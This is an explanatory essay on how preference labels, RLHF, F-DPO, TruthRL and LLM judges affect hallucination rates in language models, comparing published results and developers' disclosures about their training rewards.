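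Human-written answers can also encourage hallucination. Llama-2-70B had a precision of 53.1% before fine-tuning, when it was given five example biographies to follow, and 44.7% after fine-tuning on human-written answers. Lin and colleagues suggest that those answers contain facts the model hasn't learned, so training it to imitate them encourages it to state things it hasn't learned. When they instead used the model's own answers for factual instructions and human answers for the rest, precision was 49.5%.

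### Swapping labels that reward falsehood

Chaduvula and colleagues tried to correct preference data before training on it. They took about 80,000 pairs from the public Skywork data set, in which people and models had chosen the better answer, and GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, a program swapped them. If both answers had the same label, the original preference stood. The researchers also had a language model insert errors into correct answers to make more pairs, then balanced the mixture and kept 45,000 pairs.

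Their method, F-DPO, also changes the DPO formula for pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer. Training minimises

−log σ( β · (m − λ) )

where m measures how far training has raised the log-odds of the factual answer over the hallucinated one, and λ is 100. In ordinary DPO, λ is 0 and the pressure to favour the factual answer weakens as m grows. With λ at 100 and β at 0.1, for example, the pressure stays near its maximum until m comes close to 100.

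The next table gives the share of answers that Chaduvula and colleagues count as hallucinated, those that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with swapped labels | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
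| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

Ordinary DPO made four of these five models less accurate. Swapping the labels returned all four to about their original rate or lower, which is good evidence that pairs favouring a falsehood had caused the loss of accuracy. It doesn't show how common such pairs are in ordinary preference data, because the researchers had added artificial errors and changed the mixture. F-DPO didn't help one smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, whose rate was 9.8% before training and 11.6% afterwards.

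GPT-4o-mini produced both the training labels and the test scores, so the largest improvements may partly reflect its judgments. F-DPO changed hallucination rates by at most two percentage points on 805 general requests from AlpacaEval, where most of the models already scored well. A multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA gives stronger evidence for F-DPO because it needs no judge. Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

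The judge's factuality scores also mixed truth with acceptability. It gave one reply 1 out of 10 for encouraging a user to avoid lawyers and the authorities during a divorce. The advice may have been bad, but the judge's stated reason was mainly that it promoted illegal and unethical behaviour. Factuality scores can therefore reflect preferences rather than accuracy, even when a model assigns them.

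### RLHF compared with a reward for truth

Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL, which gives different rewards for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, with other methods, including RLHF. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered without retrieved documents, it got 53.1% of questions wrong before training, 57.8% after RLHF and 20.5% after TruthRL. These figures are averages, and the results differed greatly between question sets.

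| Question set | Before training: correct / wrong | RLHF: correct / wrong | TruthRL: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 40.1% / 44.5% | 36.7% / 35.3% | 38.7% / 16.3% |
| Natural Questions | 43.9% / 49.2% | 23.3% / 60.8% | 43.8% / 30.9% |
| HotpotQA | 34.0% / 53.9% | 17.9% / 57.3% | 33.2% / 18.9% |
| MuSiQue | 10.5% / 64.7% | 5.0% / 77.8% | 8.2% / 16.0% |

RLHF reduced wrong answers on CRAG, the only dataset used in training, but on the other datasets it increased wrong answers and roughly halved the number of correct ones. The model seems to have learned something specific to CRAG's questions, whereas TruthRL lowered the error rate on all four datasets.

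The result without documents is also RLHF's worst. Averaged over the four sets, Llama's rate of wrong answers rose by 4.7 percentage points without documents but fell by 4.5 with them. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose by 1.1 points without documents and fell by 0.9 with them.

Readers can't tell whether the comparison is fair. Wei and colleagues cite the InstructGPT method but don't report, in the paper or its appendix, what preference data or reward model they used, or whether people supplied the preferences. TruthRL also had an advantage, because the researchers trained it on the same values for correct, wrong and abstaining answers that they used to rank the methods. Labellers could apply the same standard if told to rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer and below a correct one, and a reward model trained on their labels would make the comparison fairer.

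Results depended more on what the reward measured than on whether it was automatic. Wei and colleagues' automatic reward for correctness alone led to more wrong answers than RLHF in three of the four combinations of model and setting.

### What preference labels add

The designer of an automatic reward has to know in advance what to measure, but a person comparing two answers does not. For example, someone who asks who Leon Wildes is and receives a page of immigration law can see at once that the answer is unhelpful, even if no rule forbids padding. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the main reason for using preference data is that nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want, so their choices are used instead.

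Comparisons can also reveal omissions. If a biography of Mary I leaves out how she became queen, a labeller who reads it beside a fuller one is likely to notice the gap, even without knowing the history. Labellers can weigh faults against each other, for example by preferring an answer with a minor date error to one that misses the point of the question.

Accuracy matters more for some requests than for others. One instruction in Lin and colleagues' training data is to write a story about a pig who goes to the moon, which doesn't need fact-checking. They had a model decide which instructions called for facts, and used factuality pairs only for those. Without this filter, precision on biographies rose from 45.0% to 46.8%, but the win rate on general requests fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. So a model can make some of these distinctions itself, but a reward that checks facts on every request makes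 answers less useful.

People can object to a new kind of failure before anyone has named it, but only if they keep seeing new outputs. A reward model trained on last year's comparisons has no labels for a fault that first appears during this year's training, and may score it highly. Any reader could have rejected the garbled summary about taking up gymnastics, but the training loop that produced it included no human readers.

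Preference labels can also show that people disagree, although ordinary RLHF makes poor use of this. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a detailed one, and the starting model gives each half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the reward model scores the short answer ln(0.6/0.4) higher, or about 0.41 points. The best policy under a KL penalty then gives the short answer with odds of

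exp( 0.41 / β )

With β = 1, it does so 60% of the time, which matches the labellers. With β = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, so people who want detail almost never get it. The labels contained the information needed to serve both groups, but training with a single reward and strong optimisation discarded it. A developer who keeps the individual labels could train separate reward models or give users a choice. This loss matters for tone and length, where each group may be right about what suits them, but not for a birth year, which has one correct answer.

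### Whether an LLM judge can replace the labellers

An LLM judge can also rate relevance, tone and completeness, and it can score every rollout. DeepSeek-R1's developers trained their helpfulness reward on another model's choices, so AI preferences can already provide much of this feedback. But most judges have learned from human preferences, so a developer who replaces labellers with a judge usually still depends on earlier labellers, and has less control over who they were and what they compared.

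Replacing people with automatic judges doesn't remove the biases people appear to have. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, using a judge led to longer answers with more wrong facts. In Chen and colleagues' tests at the University of Washington, rewarding a model based on an LLM judge's assessment of overall quality made long answers less accurate. These results weaken the case against human labels as much as the case for judges, because people and judges can both favour an impressive answer over a true one.

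New human labels still improved automatic scorers in 2025. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes more than 40,000 human-annotated preference samples covering science, coding, several languages and general requests. On two tests of reward models and judges, reward models trained on these samples scored 82.4% (RM-Bench) and 73.7% (JudgeBench), about 10 percentage points above the best earlier results. This shows that good new labels are valuable, but it doesn't directly compare people with an LLM judge on the same pairs.

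Reward models trained on preferences have their own weaknesses. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that the leading open models did poorly on most existing tests and missed many of the finer points of human preference, and that advanced training techniques had not helped much. They responded by improving the data, with people and AI systems selecting preference pairs together.

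Developers also need human scores to check how good an automatic judge is. Chaduvula and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's factuality scores with human ones on a sample of answers and found a correlation of 0.8. The judge's scores therefore account for only about 64% of the variation in the human scores, though the researchers call the agreement strong.

### Cost, consistency and coverage

Preference labels are expensive to collect, but a reward model trained on them can score many new answers without more labels. If a developer trained one on 40,000 comparisons and used it for a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, it would score about 5.3 million rollouts, or about 130 per comparison. An automatic fact-checker needs no comparisons, but it has to search and run a verifier for each new answer, while a reward model only has to process the answer.

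Automatic checks are usually more consistent than people, who get tired and read instructions differently. Consistency is useful for measuring progress, but it can be a disadvantage in training if the checker is wrong. Random mistakes by labellers partly cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of labels, but a fact-checker's repeated failure to find evidence about an obscure novelist does not. Nor does a bias that most labellers share, such as a preference for confident answers, even if more labels of the same kind are added.

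People can also compare almost any two outputs, including poems and condolence letters, which have no answer key. Their judgements are least reliable for claims outside their knowledge, where a search can help most. Preferences and fact checks are therefore better used together than as replacements for each other.

### Ways to combine truth and preference

The label-swapping rule in F-DPO ranks a factual answer above a hallucinated one, however well written the hallucinated one is. Preferences decide only between answers with the same label. The rule is simple but crude, because a detailed answer with one small error ranks below a bare but correct one. To reduce this problem, the labelling instructions also count vague answers and missing critical facts as hallucination, so the label covers much more than false statements.

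Lin and colleagues tested a more gradual trade-off. They added the instruction-following score, which runs from 1 to 5, to five times the factual precision, which runs from 0 to 1. One point for following instructions could make up for a fall of 20 percentage points in precision. This gave a biography precision of 45.1% and a win rate of 50.1%, close to the 44.9% and 51.7% from separate sets of pairs. A single score can thus represent both goals if its designer measures truth separately and chooses its weight. Rule-Based Rewards combine scores in a similar way for safety.

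### What developers say about their training

Developers publish detailed tests of how their models behave but much less about the rewards used to train them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, says paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also says training after pre-training aims to match the values in Claude's constitution. Anthropic therefore uses both human preferences and a written standard, but its description of training doesn't explain how it combines them or whether any reward penalises false statements. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in this description for the next version, released in November.

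In Anthropic's tests on factual questions without access to documents, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. The results don't show why. A smaller penalty for wrong answers would have this effect, but different training data could also make a model more likely to answer.

OpenAI also gives only partial information. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, examples created by vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data from its own models, but doesn't mention preference labels or rewards. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes part of the model's better alignment to improvements in "our grading during reinforcement learning". Such grading could come from people, programs or other models.

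OpenAI has disclosed somewhat more about GPT-5. TBPN Digest's *Max Schwarzer on GPT-5's post-training breakthrough* (2025) summarises remarks by Schwarzer, who led much of the research for that model. According to this second-hand account, he sees hallucination and unsafe behaviour as the same basic problem, a faulty reward function, and the remedy includes reliably penalising false statements. The account doesn't explain how OpenAI detected them. For safety, OpenAI has also published its safe-completion formula.

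DeepSeek has published a more specific recipe for its open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. The recipe includes answer checks for mathematics and code and a reward for helpfulness, but neither of these verifies the facts in a biography.
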